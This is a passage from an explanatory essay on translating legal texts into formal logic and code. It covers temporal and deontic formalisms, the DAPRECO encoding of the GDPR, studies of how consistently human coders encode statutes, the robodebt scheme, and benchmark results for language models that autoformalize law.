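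Real laws contain similar deadlines. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, work with a related logic that covers all 84 clauses about transmitting health information in the privacy rule of HIPAA, a US health law. One of their examples is a policy that an organisation must answer a person's request for her own records as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at the latest. In the notation used here, its core would be:

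`request(P, R) IMPLIES (NOT feasible(P, R)) UNTIL[0,30 days] answers(P, R)`

Answering must be infeasible at every time-point until the answer goes out. The formula expresses the 30 days exactly, but a person still has to decide when answering was feasible.

### Permitted, or forbidden and made good

An MFOTL formula is true or false of a log, so the problem with "must" can come back in a new form. Suppose the bank adds that an assistant that misses the deadline in R4 must report the case to a compliance officer within 72 hours of the transfer. If the drafter joins the two duties with OR, an assistant that never tells the customer but files the report has kept the rule perfectly. It is safer to leave R4 as it is and write a second formula:

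```
ALWAYS (FORALL T, C.
  (mistaken_transfer(T, C) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,24 hours] tells(C, T))
    IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,72 hours] reports(T))
```

A program can then check the two formulas separately and find that the assistant broke the first and kept the second.

The computer scientist Guido Governatori has argued that such problems make temporal logic a poor fit for law. Robaldo and colleagues retell his example, from an Australian privacy bill. The rules forbid collecting two kinds of information, A and B. A court order permits collecting A, and anyone permitted to collect A may also collect B. Someone who collects A unlawfully can make up for it by destroying the information unread. If someone without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys A, collecting B is still a breach. But Governatori showed that linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of MFOTL without data or clock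 times, can classify the whole sequence as compliant. It is impossible to tell from a log of conduct alone whether collecting A was permitted or only made up for afterwards.

A drafter can avoid this error by replacing "anyone permitted to collect A" with the ground for that permission, a court order. The formal rule then no longer follows the wording of the law, and someone must remember to change it if Parliament adds another ground for collecting A. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* reports that researchers still disagree about whether temporal logic suits compliance rules, although linear temporal logic seems to be the most popular language for writing them.

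### People without ties

Robaldo and colleagues keep duties as pairs and add time and data through reification, which turns facts and events into things that other statements can mention. Instead of `blond(John)` they write `blond'(e, John)`, where e is the state of John's being blond. A separate statement, `RexistAtTime(e, t)`, means that e really exists at time t. The logic can then represent John's wish to be blond without implying that he is.

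Reification also lets one duty refer to another, because it treats being obliged as a state like any other. Under Article 17(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, an organisation that has published personal data and *is obliged* to erase it must also inform others who are processing the data. Plain input/output pairs cannot express this rule, because one pair cannot refer to a duty that another creates.

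The cost is readability. Robaldo and colleagues give the example of a rule that anyone without a tie, and anyone who is blond, ought to leave the room. With the variables renamed, their formula for it is:

```
∀x ∀t (
  ∃e1 ∃e2 ∃e3 ∃e4 ∃y
    [ RexistAtTime(e1, t) ∧ or'(e1, e2, e3) ∧ blond'(e3, x) ∧
      not'(e2, e4) ∧ wearing'(e4, x, y) ∧ tie(y) ],
  ∃e5
    [ RexistAtTime(e5, t) ∧ leave'(e5, x, Room) ]
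) ∈ O
```

The comma after the first square bracket separates the condition from the conclusion, and "∈ O" places the pair among the obligations. In the condition, y is a tie, e4 is wearing it, e2 is not wearing it, e3 is being blond, and e1 is the state in which at least one of e2 and e3 holds. In the conclusion, e5 is leaving. Throughout, t is a time. The tie is t1 in the original, although t1 is a time in other formulas by the same team.

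Wiles says that no lawyer will ever write this formula but calls it faithful, which is doubtful. Taken literally, the condition requires only that there be *some* tie the person is not wearing, so a man in a red tie meets it if the facts also mention a blue tie he left at home. The ordinary logical condition `NOT (EXISTS T. tie(T) AND wears(X, T))` avoids this because the "not" covers every tie. The formula also uses the same t on both sides, so the person must leave at the same moment that they are without a tie. That hardly matters for a made-up sentence about a room, but reusing t in this way caused a real error in the team's version of the GDPR.

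### The GDPR in 966 formulas

Researchers at the universities of Luxembourg and Bologna built the DAPRECO knowledge base, a translation of most of the GDPR into reified input/output logic. It leaves out Articles 51 to 76, which deal mainly with supervisory authorities. Its 966 formulas consist of 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 definitions. There are so many definitions partly because each duty or permission needs an extra rule before other rules can refer to it. Robaldo and colleagues had not yet built the reasoning methods that would check an organisation's compliance against the formulas.

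Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, at ETH Zurich, wrote algorithms that converted all 966 formulas into MFOTL. The algorithms turned pairs into implications and replaced the patterns that stood for time with temporal operators. The team then examined the DAPRECO formulas for seven articles of the GDPR and described one correction in detail.

Article 7(1) requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. Heavily shortened, the converted formula and the corrected one are:

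```
Before:  processing(P) AND gives_consent(A, Person) AND ...
           IMPLIES able_to_demonstrate(Controller, A)

After:   processing(P) AND based_on(P, A)
           AND ONCE gives_consent(A, Person, ...) AND ...
           IMPLIES able_to_demonstrate(Controller, A)
```

The "controller" is the organisation responsible for the data. In the first version, the duty exists only if the processing and the giving of consent happen at the same time. If a customer consents in January and the company uses her data in March, the company has no duty in March to show that she consented, which defeats the purpose of the article. Adding `ONCE` fixes this by making the duty apply if consent was given at the time of processing or earlier.

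The predicates also needed correcting. The original linked the processing to a purpose and the purpose to a consent, while the article refers to processing "based on consent". Hublet and colleagues linked the processing directly to the act of consent and wrote out two "for every" quantifiers that the original had left implicit.

Legal experts had already validated the DAPRECO version, and the project used Article 7(1) as the example to demonstrate its validation method. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos designed this method, described in *An Agile Approach to Validate a Formal Representation of the GDPR*, because legal experts usually don't know logic. The experts judged the formulas for accuracy, completeness, correctness, consistency and conciseness. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the error likely survived because nobody had documented what the predicates meant, so the experts could not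 assess them together with the rules, and because the representation of time was too complex for even the experts to use properly.

These two explanations are connected. If `gives_consent` meant a lasting state, true from agreement until withdrawal, the original formula would be roughly right. The formula is wrong if the predicate means the act of agreeing, as its name suggests. Unless the predicate's meaning is documented, a reviewer could approve the formula under one meaning while a programmer implements the other.

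The conversion does not seem to have introduced the error, although Hublet and colleagues found that reification lacked an exact semantics and had to reconstruct one from descriptions in earlier papers. The formula that Robaldo and colleagues print for Article 6(1)(a), under which consent makes processing lawful, also requires the processing and the giving of consent to exist at the same time. Their formulas for Articles 17(2) and 33(2) allow a notification to come later. The language could therefore express a sequence of events, but Robaldo and colleagues used this for duties to act later and not for consent given earlier.

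The ETH study had no legal experts, and Hublet and colleagues call it preliminary. The lack of experts matters little for their main point, since they can cite a standard legal commentary and few lawyers would claim that consent must coincide with every use of the data. It matters more for the rest of the corrected formula. They object that the original consent predicate does not identify the controller, but the variable they add stands for the processor, the company that handles data on the controller's behalf. They also leave the controller's appointment of the processor without a `ONCE`, so if the log records an appointment only on the day it happens, the duty to demonstrate consent disappears again the next day.

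*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) still cites DAPRECO as an "effective, manual application of logic" to the GDPR. The ETH group has concluded that lawyers and programmers need a language that is easier to read than MFOTL. Its newer language, Lex, compiles into MFOTL but arranges rules under the law's article and paragraph numbers and uses words such as "whenever", "oblige" and "except". Drafters can also attach an English description to each event, which addresses the problem of undocumented predicates.

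Degelo, who helped develop Lex, acknowledges that Lex cannot ensure that a formal text captures what the law means. An example in his thesis illustrates this by encoding European rules on marketing emails, under which a business needs prior consent but may write to existing customers about similar products unless they have objected. In the printed code, the consent event lists the business before the customer and the objection event lists the customer before the business, but the rules give both events the same two variables in the same order. Taken literally, the exception for existing customers therefore depends on whether the business has objected to emails from the customer. Degelo's trial on a ticket-selling platform could not have revealed this error, because he assumed that every customer had objected.

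## How lawyers and programmers translate a text into rules

A careful colleague could catch a slip such as swapping two variables. Other differences between a text and its formal version arise because the text leaves something open, such as when the 24 hours in R4 begin. Whoever encodes the rule has to choose, and two competent people may choose differently.

Organisations often divide these choices between lawyers and programmers. In French government agencies, according to Merigoux and colleagues, lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language that explains how they interpret the statute, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. New Zealand's Better Rules report attributed errors to such handovers.

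### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In late 2020 Witt and colleagues measured how much people agree when they encode the same law separately. Three legally trained research assistants, who had worked together before, encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in a language based on defeasible deontic logic. Each had up to 7.5 hours a week for two weeks.

In the first week, each participant worked alone on the four sections that make exceptions for purposes such as research and parody. At the start of the second week, the three met for two hours and agreed on a list of key predicates. They then worked alone on three other sections, about what copyright covers and what infringes it.

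A program compared the results in pairs. For each pair, it divided the number of predicates the two coders had in common by the average number they had written, then did the same for rules. If one coder writes 50 predicates, another writes 70, and 6 are identical, the similarity is 6 divided by 60, or 10%. The research team then cleaned the files by hand. They put names into one format, removed words such as "the", changed verbs to the present tense and repaired rules that would not run, then ran the comparison again.

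| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Predicates, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The paper's introduction reports that the similarity of "encoded rules" rose from 4.27% to 57.64%, but its results show that these figures are for predicates. The coders wrote almost no identical rules in either week.

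The coders disagreed less than the figures before cleaning suggest. Much of the disagreement was over spelling and format, since cleaning alone raised the first week's agreement on predicates from about 4% to about 40%. The program also compared text rather than meaning. If one coder writes "if A or B, then C" and another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", the program finds no match, even though both versions lead to the same conclusions.

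The second week's figure for predicates may instead overstate agreement, because the coders could take names from a shared list, and two people who use the same name may still understand it differently. The experiment also can't show how much the meeting helped, because the coders had a week's more practice by then and the new sections may have been easier to encode consistently. Witt and colleagues accept that they cannot compare the two weeks directly, and that three people are too few for conclusions about other coders.

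### One provision, two encodings

Under section 31(1)(c) of the Act, the owner of the copyright in a literary, musical or dramatic work has the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of it commercially. The provision makes an exception for computer programs, which count as literary works. Two of the participants encoded it as follows, with the names shortened and made uniform here:

```
Coder 1
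a1: covered_work, not computer_program  ⇒  rental_right

Coder 2
b1: covered_work      ⇒  rental_right
b2: computer_program  ⇒  not rental_right
b2 > b1
```

The first coder made the exception a condition of the rule. The second wrote it as a separate rule that defeats the general one. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound and the first arguably more straightforward. By their own account of the logic, however, the two versions do not always give the same result:

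| What the facts establish about a covered work | Coder 1 | Coder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It is not a computer program | Rental right | Rental right |
| It is a computer program | No conclusion | No rental right |
| Nothing either way | No conclusion | Rental right |

As in the encoding of R1, "not" means actually false, so a1 applies only if someone has established that the work isn't a computer program, while b1 prevails unless someone has established that it is one. Suppose a clerk enters a song and doesn't think to record that it isn't a computer program. Only the second version then gives the songwriter the rental right. A lawyer who compared the two versions with the Act could easily approve both.

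### Where the coders diverged

An earlier report on the same experiment, *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021), attributed the differences to the difficulty of interpreting statutes, the level of detail each coder chose, and the coding language, which allows several ways of writing the same thing.

The level of detail varied widely between coders. For the "research or study" exception, one coder used a single predicate, `purposeOf.researchOrStudy`, and another used eight. In the first week, one coder wrote 47 predicates in total and another wrote 106. The level of detail can matter legally. In a 1990 case, an Australian court considered separately whether an activity was "research" and whether it was "study", and a single predicate cannot represent an activity that is one but not the other. Witt and colleagues recommend starting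 with the more detailed predicates and adding a rule that combines them.

Coders also differed over the word "shall". Section 40(2) lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether copying for research is fair. Two participants encoded these as duties. The third wrote them as plain conclusions, so the program would infer that the decision-maker *had* considered them, which is the same mistake as writing R4 without its "must". Only one participant's printed rules include all five matters. The other two sets omit how much of the work someone copied, a difference that Witt and colleagues do not discuss.

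Open-ended lists are difficult to translate into rules. Under section 36(1A), the matters to consider in deciding whether someone authorised an infringement "include" three that the Act names. A court may consider others, but a rule with exactly three conditions excludes them.

Cross-references can be ambiguous too. One paragraph of section 31 refers to "the first-mentioned work", and the coder has to read back to find which work that is. Most sections also depend on definitions elsewhere in the Act, and some on other statutes. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) cites a much older analysis that found 48 possible readings of a two-sentence provision.

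Even numerical rules such as speed limits need interpretation. The Oxford Uehiro Centre describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets for the same recorded commute. A programmer has to decide whether a driver who drifts above the limit three times in a minute has committed one offence or three.

### Programmers and law students

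Agreement between coders is only indirect evidence of quality, since they may all make the same mistake. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, checked the results against the law. They asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a website that asks people about their debts and predicts whether this part of the law applies to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The 19 computer scientists were students or recent graduates with industry experience. Teams had up to five hours, and all finished early.

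The extract covers three kinds of debt that bankruptcy normally does not cancel: debts from fraud or similar wrongdoing, family support such as alimony, and obligations to repay educational benefits. The last kind can be cancelled if repayment would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment, so someone may have to keep paying child support but still have a student loan cancelled.

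Thirteen of the 15 tools got this structure wrong, including five of the six that a law student had helped to build. Some showed no more questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned about possible relief from a student loan. Several teams of computer scientists thought that people could escape debts arising from fraud by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked that this seemed wrong but appeared to follow from the text.

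The law students mostly understood the provision, but their teams' code usually didn't reflect that understanding. In five of the six mixed teams, the law students wrote outlines or drew flowcharts for their partners. These often omitted what should happen to someone with several kinds of debt, and the computer scientists treated them as authoritative. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the partners repeatedly went back to the law together, and the law student learned enough about the code to write instructions in a similar form.

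None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised "undue hardship" as legally ambiguous. Six asked users whether it applied to them, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out. All the law students saw the ambiguity, but five of the six mixed teams resolved it by making the test stricter than the courts do. Many of the law students thought a computer needed a sharp boundary, so they replaced the courts' "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it.

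The participants did not notice their errors. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students would have put their tool on a public legal advice website. Fifteen of the computer scientists, but none of the law students, agreed that court clerks could record their tool's output as the official outcome of cases.

This study is strong evidence that adding a lawyer does not guarantee a correct translation, but it is too small to show whether a lawyer helps, since one correct tool out of six is almost the same result as one out of nine. Escher and colleagues think their conditions resemble those of legal hackathons and small non-profits more than those of experienced companies with large budgets.

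The teams also wrote ordinary web code, in which the order of the questions was part of the program. A formal version could apply a rule to each debt D separately:

```
not_cancelled(D) if from_fraud(D)
not_cancelled(D) if family_support(D)
not_cancelled(D) if educational_benefit(D) and not undue_hardship(D)
```

A program that runs these rules on every debt cannot stop after the first debt, so writing the rules in this form would have prevented some of the errors. It would not have corrected a team that believed a student loan wipes out a debt from fraud, because the team could have written that belief as a fourth rule.

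### A company's reading of a financial law

Burdon and colleagues studied a more professional setting, where three legally trained coders started work in May 2021 on encoding an Australian law that requires companies to define a target market for each financial product they issue. Realta Logic, a company that designs business systems, paid for the project, and its two founders are among the paper's authors.

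The coders first encoded what they could from the wording alone and listed every ambiguity. They and the academics on the project then gathered material on each, such as the regulator's guidance. Realta decided how to resolve each ambiguity, mainly by considering what businesses need in order to comply, and the coders wrote the final version.

Some of the problems came from the law itself. Its definition of "target market" refers to another section, which relies on the "ordinary meaning" of the same term. Other problems came from the way programs treat names. Two sections contain the same clause word for word, but one is about keeping records and the other prohibits certain conduct. The team gave the clause a different predicate in each section to preserve the context. A program treats the two predicates as unrelated, so someone has to enter the same fact twice or write a rule that links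 them.

The hardest provision requires that it be "reasonable to conclude" that a product would "likely" suit the customers who buy it. The coders could copy these words into a predicate, but that did little to show a business what to do. In its more specific guide, the regulator asks for a target market with "objective, tangible parameters". The Act does not contain that requirement, and Australian courts have held that such guidance has no legal force. A company that follows an encoding with the extra requirement may be safer from the regulator, but the code no longer shows what Parliament enacted unless it labels the addition.

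Burdon and colleagues conclude that coders need to combine technical, legal and regulatory viewpoints and record which one they used for each decision. They report no error rates and did not compare separate encodings, so their study shows what kinds of choices arise but not how often people get them wrong. It also shows that a private company may end up making these choices. A list of ambiguities would at least let an auditor find those choices.

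### Robodebt

A wrong interpretation does the most damage when a computer applies it to everyone. Australia's "robodebt" scheme automatically compared welfare records with other data and raised debts against people it judged overpaid. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a man earned 26,000 dollars in six months, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the rest of the year. The calculation would treat him as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so he would seem overpaid.

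According to Witt and colleagues, legal errors in the system led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of wrong debts, and the resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration".

Robodebt is only weak evidence for rule languages that an auditor can read, and it is not evidence against them because nobody had written it in one. The line `fortnightly_income = annual_income / 26` would have made the assumption easy for a lawyer to see. But a readable rule helps only if someone with the power to change it wants to get it right. Escher and colleagues cite research that traces the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and save money, even though the developers could have used standards that lawyers and officials had put forward.

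### Remedies and their evidence

Agreed vocabularies have the most supporting evidence. Witt and colleagues propose banks of standard legal predicates, and their second-week results suggest that a shared list makes encodings easier to combine. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) tested a stricter method on the same Act with two groups of four law students in Dhaka. The students learned to build predicates from the grammar of a sentence, turning "copyright subsists in the work" into `Copyright_Subsist_Work`.

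While the researchers monitored them, the two groups agreed on 88.9% of predicates and 86.7% of rules. When they encoded other sections independently, agreement fell to 46.83% and 18.05%. Even after the researchers matched differently worded rules that had the same meaning, the groups agreed on only 37.5% of the rules they had written independently. The paper reports a large improvement over the earlier experiment, but the comparison is loose because that experiment tested individuals who had a different kind of help. The high scores may also be due as much to the monitoring as to the method.

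Escher and colleagues illustrate a limit of shared vocabularies with the word "child", which US federal law defines in several dozen ways. If every encoding used the same standard predicate for "child", the encodings would be consistent with each other but would misstate the law wherever a statute defines the word differently.

Witt and colleagues also want a legal review, separate from the technical validation that checks whether the rules run and follow the conventions of the language. In this review, which they call legal alignment, coders reread each provision in the context of the whole Act, consider its purpose and any court decisions, and test the encoding on example cases. The review found problems that the technical checks could have missed, such as the single predicate for research and study. But the team ran only preliminary tests with selected cases and did not measure how many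 errors the review removed. Legal review can also fail, as it did when experts approved the faulty formula for Article 7(1) of the GDPR. No review can make an encoding authoritative in Australia, because only the courts can settle what a statute means, and the federal courts do not give advice before a dispute arises.

The most ambitious remedy is for lawyers and programmers to work together from the start. Merigoux and colleagues recommend pairing them on one document that contains both the statute and the code, with the programmer writing and the lawyer reviewing. The successful mixed team in the bankruptcy experiment worked in much the same way, but it was only one team. New Zealand's Better Rules team wanted to go further and draft the law and the code at the same time. A drafter who noticed an ambiguous phrase such as "the first-mentioned work" could then change the law itself, which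 someone encoding an existing statute cannot do. None of these experiments tested that advantage, because they all used statutes already in force.

Witt and colleagues warn that drafting law and code together may also push drafters towards strict categories and away from the discretion that legislators often leave on purpose. The law students who replaced "undue hardship" with a poverty line did this within a few hours, without being asked. A legislature would have the authority to make the same change, but people just above the line would lose a chance of relief that judges can now give them.

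## How language models translate a text into rules

Encoding law by hand is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. At that rate, one person would need three to four years to encode the 3,500-page French tax code, while parliament kept amending it. Researchers have therefore turned to large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and can write code as well as prose.

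Most systems go through roughly the same steps. Horner and colleagues tested models on an Australian industry code for phone companies. One of its clauses lets a company close a complaint only if the customer agrees or the company has complied with certain other clauses. A typical system would handle it like this:

1. A model splits the text into short pieces, because it may lose details from a long passage.
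2. It fixes a vocabulary of predicates, such as `complaint(X)` and `customer_consents(X)`.
3. It writes rules with these predicates, for example that the company may close a complaint if the customer consents.
4. A parser checks the grammar, and a solver looks for contradictions and for rules that can never apply.
5. The model receives the error messages and repairs the rules.
6. A person compares the rules with the text and approves them.

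The solver is often an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula over numbers, text and other data, or proves that none exist. Neither the parser nor the solver has access to the original text, so they cannot detect omissions. One formalisation that Horner and colleagues discuss has four correct permissions to close a complaint but omits the ban on closing any other complaint. All four rules are grammatical and consistent, but a program that used them would never flag anything the company did. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends a coverage check, which tests whether every requirement in the text has at least one formal rule. But if the clause counts as one requirement, this formalisation would also pass that check.

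Automatic repair can hide problems in the source text. When a check fails, the model may have mistranslated the text, or the text itself may be ambiguous. A model told to remove a contradiction may just choose one of the conflicting rules. Catala was designed so that the program stops instead and someone calls a lawyer.

Some systems also add facts that the text leaves unstated. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a pipeline for traffic rules in which the model adds, for example, what a line marking means for overtaking. These facts may be necessary, but an auditor won't find them in the source, so the system should label them as additions.

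*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates written instructions for AI agents into Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon. One component mechanically checks the policies for grammatical errors and contradictions, and another compares them with the intent of the instructions. The process repeats until the policies reach a threshold on the mechanical check, which does not test whether they match the instructions' meaning.

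### Four sentences and three silent errors

In August 2026, Wiles published a detailed catalogue of the errors GPT-4 made when translating four English sentences into a form of input/output logic, written in the Wolfram programming language. He tested the version of GPT-4 that ChatGPT offered on 11 January 2024, in one long session, and judged the results himself.

| Sentence, in short | What the accepted code did |
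|---|---|
| Anyone without a tie, and anyone blond, must leave the room | Ordered everyone out, including a woman who wore a tie and was not blond |
| Every man must run | Worked, but treated any name it received as a man's |
| If a manager must do something, the manager's secretary must note it down | Imposed the duty on the wrong people |
| A satellite must stay more than 200 km from the International Space Station | Measured the distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude |

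Wiles accepted all four translations and found the errors in three of them only while preparing his paper. The third sentence had already taken three attempts. With the syntax simplified, the final code was:

```
manager_duties = [attend_meeting, review_reports, conduct_evaluation]

manager_obliged(manager, action):
    true if action is in manager_duties

rule(manager, action, secretary):
    if manager_obliged(manager, action)
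        then secretary must write action in the agenda
        else no obligation
```

The model also wrote three tests, with the expected result of each in a comment. In the first, John has to attend a meeting, so Alice must write it down. In the second, Sarah need not note document signing for Mike because it is not on the list. In the third, Dave reviews reports, and Laura should have no obligation because Dave is not a manager, but the program returned that she must write it down.

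The error is in `manager_obliged`, which receives a manager's name but never uses it, so any name triggers the duty as long as the action is on the list. The code also defines `isManager`, but the rule never calls it. Calling it would not have helped, because `isManager` labels any name it receives a manager, and nothing in the program records that Dave isn't one. The code also doesn't check whether Laura is Dave's secretary, or a secretary at all.

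This study is weak evidence of how often models fail, because it covers only four sentences and one model, which is now almost three years old. It is more useful for separating errors that people notice from errors that they don't. In a warm-up example, the model called a function that does not exist, so the code didn't run and the mistake was obvious. The model also left out time unless Wiles asked for it, which a reader can see by inspecting the rules. The three wrong norms were harder to notice because they ran without an error message and read well.

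### What newer systems achieve

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stronger model, GPT-5, to write a small program for each article of a law. Each program has one condition for whether the article applies and another for whether the organisation complied. A second prompt scores the program from 0 to 5 on each of five criteria, and GPT-5 revises it, for up to ten rounds. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, then answers factual questions about a case, and the programs use its answers to determine which articles the organisation violated.

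The main results are F1 scores, which are high only if a system finds most of the real violations and raises few false alarms. The data for the first two laws mix real court cases, privacy policies and invented scenarios. The Korean data are 406 decisions by the country's privacy regulator, summarised by GPT-5.

| Law | Code-as-Auditor | Best other translation method | Qwen2.5-7B without formal rules |
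|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 90.7 | 87.6 | 46.0 |
| GDPR | 61.2 | 57.8 | 43.5 |
| Korean privacy act | 55.3 | 43.0 | 29.4 |

In one Korean case, an agency gave facial images to contractors in June 2020 but didn't publish the details until October 2021. An ordinary LLM identified the disclosure and classified the agency as compliant, while Code-as-Auditor detected the delay. Code-as-Auditor found 80% of the violations across the Korean cases, but this rate and its F1 score together imply that fewer than half of the violations it reported were real.

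Formal rules clearly help a small model, but they add much less to a strong one. On a test about US telemarketing rules, Code-as-Auditor was right in 92.0% of cases and GPT-5 on its own in 90.7%. On US tax law, Code-as-Auditor scored 82.7% and GPT-5 Mini 81.3%. Scores varied enough between runs that both differences could be due to chance. The scores also measure verdicts, so they don't show whether an error came from a mistranslated rule or a misread fact.

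More self-checking eventually lowered the score, which was 12.7 points lower on the GDPR and 16.3 points lower on the Korean act after 14 rounds than after ten. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their loop certifies only that the procedure is well formed, not that the code preserves the statute's meaning.

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Chinese criminal law, with a dataset of 11,200 real cases. One language model translates the statutes into formal rules. Two others, one instructed to argue for the prosecution and one for the defence, extract facts and propose statutes. The SMT solver Z3 then discards statutes whose conditions the facts do not meet, and a final model writes the verdict.

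In choosing the articles that define particular crimes, the system reached an F1 score of 0.75, against 0.70 for GPT-4o alone. For general provisions, such as those on repeat offenders, it scored 0.35, against 0.24 for the best competing system. The sentences it predicted differed from the real ones by 17.3 months on average, compared with 16.0 for Claude 4 Sonnet without a solver. The system had the lowest error only when the researchers supplied the correct statutes, at 12.1 months against 14.9 for DeepSeek V3. Removing the solver seems to raise the error to 25.3 months, but that variant has the same scores as a baseline in which GPT-4o looks up the statutes, so it may lack other parts of the system too.

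A solver helps so little with prison sentences because the rule it applies fixes only a range. In one of the paper's examples, a man with earlier drug convictions sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets. The solver placed this in the range of up to three years in prison. The final model chose two years and the court had imposed 14 months, both of which the rule allows.

A third system checks data transfers against Japanese privacy law without translating the law into formal rules. In *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2025) had three agents analyse each case in prose and a fourth decide. On 200 invented cases, the group was right 72% of the time and a single agent 51%, both using the old model GPT-3.5-turbo. Most of the gain came from clearly lawful transfers, where accuracy rose from 16% to 90%, while accuracy on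 ambiguous cases didn't improve. This is some evidence that dividing work between agents helps, but it isn't evidence for using formal rules.

### Correct grammar, wrong meaning

Translation benchmarks compare a model's rules with a reference version written by people or a program. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) took French provisions from the published Catala programs and set 89 aside for testing. The models also received the definitions that each piece of code needed, so they did not have to invent a vocabulary. *Closing the Loop* reports that GPT-4.1, given a few similar examples, wrote grammatical Catala in 88.8% of cases.

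The benchmark's other scores measure how closely the output resembles the reference, and it never runs the code. In one housing-benefit rule, the reference applies until the end of September 2023, while the version by another model, Qwen2.5-Coder, applies until the end of December. The two are otherwise identical in the printed extract. If a different rule sets the amount from October, that rule and Qwen2.5-Coder's version would both apply for three months, and Catala would stop with a conflict.

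In temporal logic, a program can test whether two formulas mean the same. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) each report both grammar and meaning, for linear temporal logic:

| Source | System | Correct grammar | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Its own specialised system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
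| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B with grammar tools and retrieved examples | 92.8% | 38.5% |

These models are old or small, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better. The gap between the columns is more informative than the scores. Tools that force a model to write valid formulas work very well, but most of the formulas they make valid still have the wrong meaning. The test sentences can also be more uniform than real law. The three datasets in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) were all generated from 43 templates.

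Horner and colleagues come closest to testing the translation of real duties. They compared models' rules with the 52 rules in an expert encoding of 22 passages on complaints from one code. The models labelled every predicate correctly as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on other passages from the same code produced the best-balanced result. It wrote 45 rules, and 36 of them (80% of its own rules and 69% of the experts') matched an expert rule in both condition and conclusion.

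Most errors seemed to come from the choice of predicates. When the researchers listed the predicates from earlier passages and asked a model to reuse them, it used them where they did not belong. The models also mishandled cross-references. They created a suitable predicate for "complied with clause 8.2.1(c)" but did not reuse it, so someone would have to enter by hand whether the company had complied.

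The expert encoding also had gaps. One passage requires the company to explain its priorities both to customers who are unhappy with the timeframes and to customers who want urgent treatment. The experts wrote a rule only for the first group. Some models wrote rules for both, and the scoring counted the extra rules as mistakes. Human coders also disagree with each other about the same provisions, so any such score depends partly on whose reading the reference contains.

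### Comparing independent translations

If a translator makes random slips, a second translation should expose them. Suppose two models translate R4, the bank's duty to tell customers about a mistaken transfer within 24 hours. Let *a* be the hour of the transfer, *n* the hour when someone notices the mistake and *m* the hour of the message. One model writes *m* − *a* ≤ 24 and the other *m* − *n* ≤ 24. A solver can search for values that satisfy one formula and break the other, such as *a* = 0, *n* = 20 and *m* = 30. The bank then has to decide whether a message is late if it goes out 30 hours after the transfer but 10 hours after someone noticed the mistake.

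This only works if both translations use the same names. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) rejects formal comparison partly because a correct translation may use different names, and uses another LLM to judge the meaning instead. Fixing the vocabulary first solves that problem, but then any fault in the vocabulary affects every translation. If the bank's only predicate is `mistaken_transfer`, with none for noticing the mistake, every translation will count the time limit from the transfer.

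Agreement is also weak evidence when translators tend to make the same mistakes. Several models might well choose the same convenient distance function for the satellite rule, and a solver would find their versions equivalent. People working separately sometimes make the same mistakes too, as the bankruptcy experiment showed.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to make the errors more independent. It uses Z3 to check whether an LLM's formula is equivalent to one that a fixed program derives from the grammar of the sentence. This can catch a condition that the LLM invented or dropped. It cannot determine when the 24 hours begin, because the grammar of R4 doesn't specify that.

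Another approach is to sample many translations from one model and discard those that fail an equivalence check. But *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that an ambiguous sentence may have no single formal counterpart. For a legal text, disagreement among the translations is then worth reporting, and a filter that keeps only the most common version removes it.

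### Translating back into English

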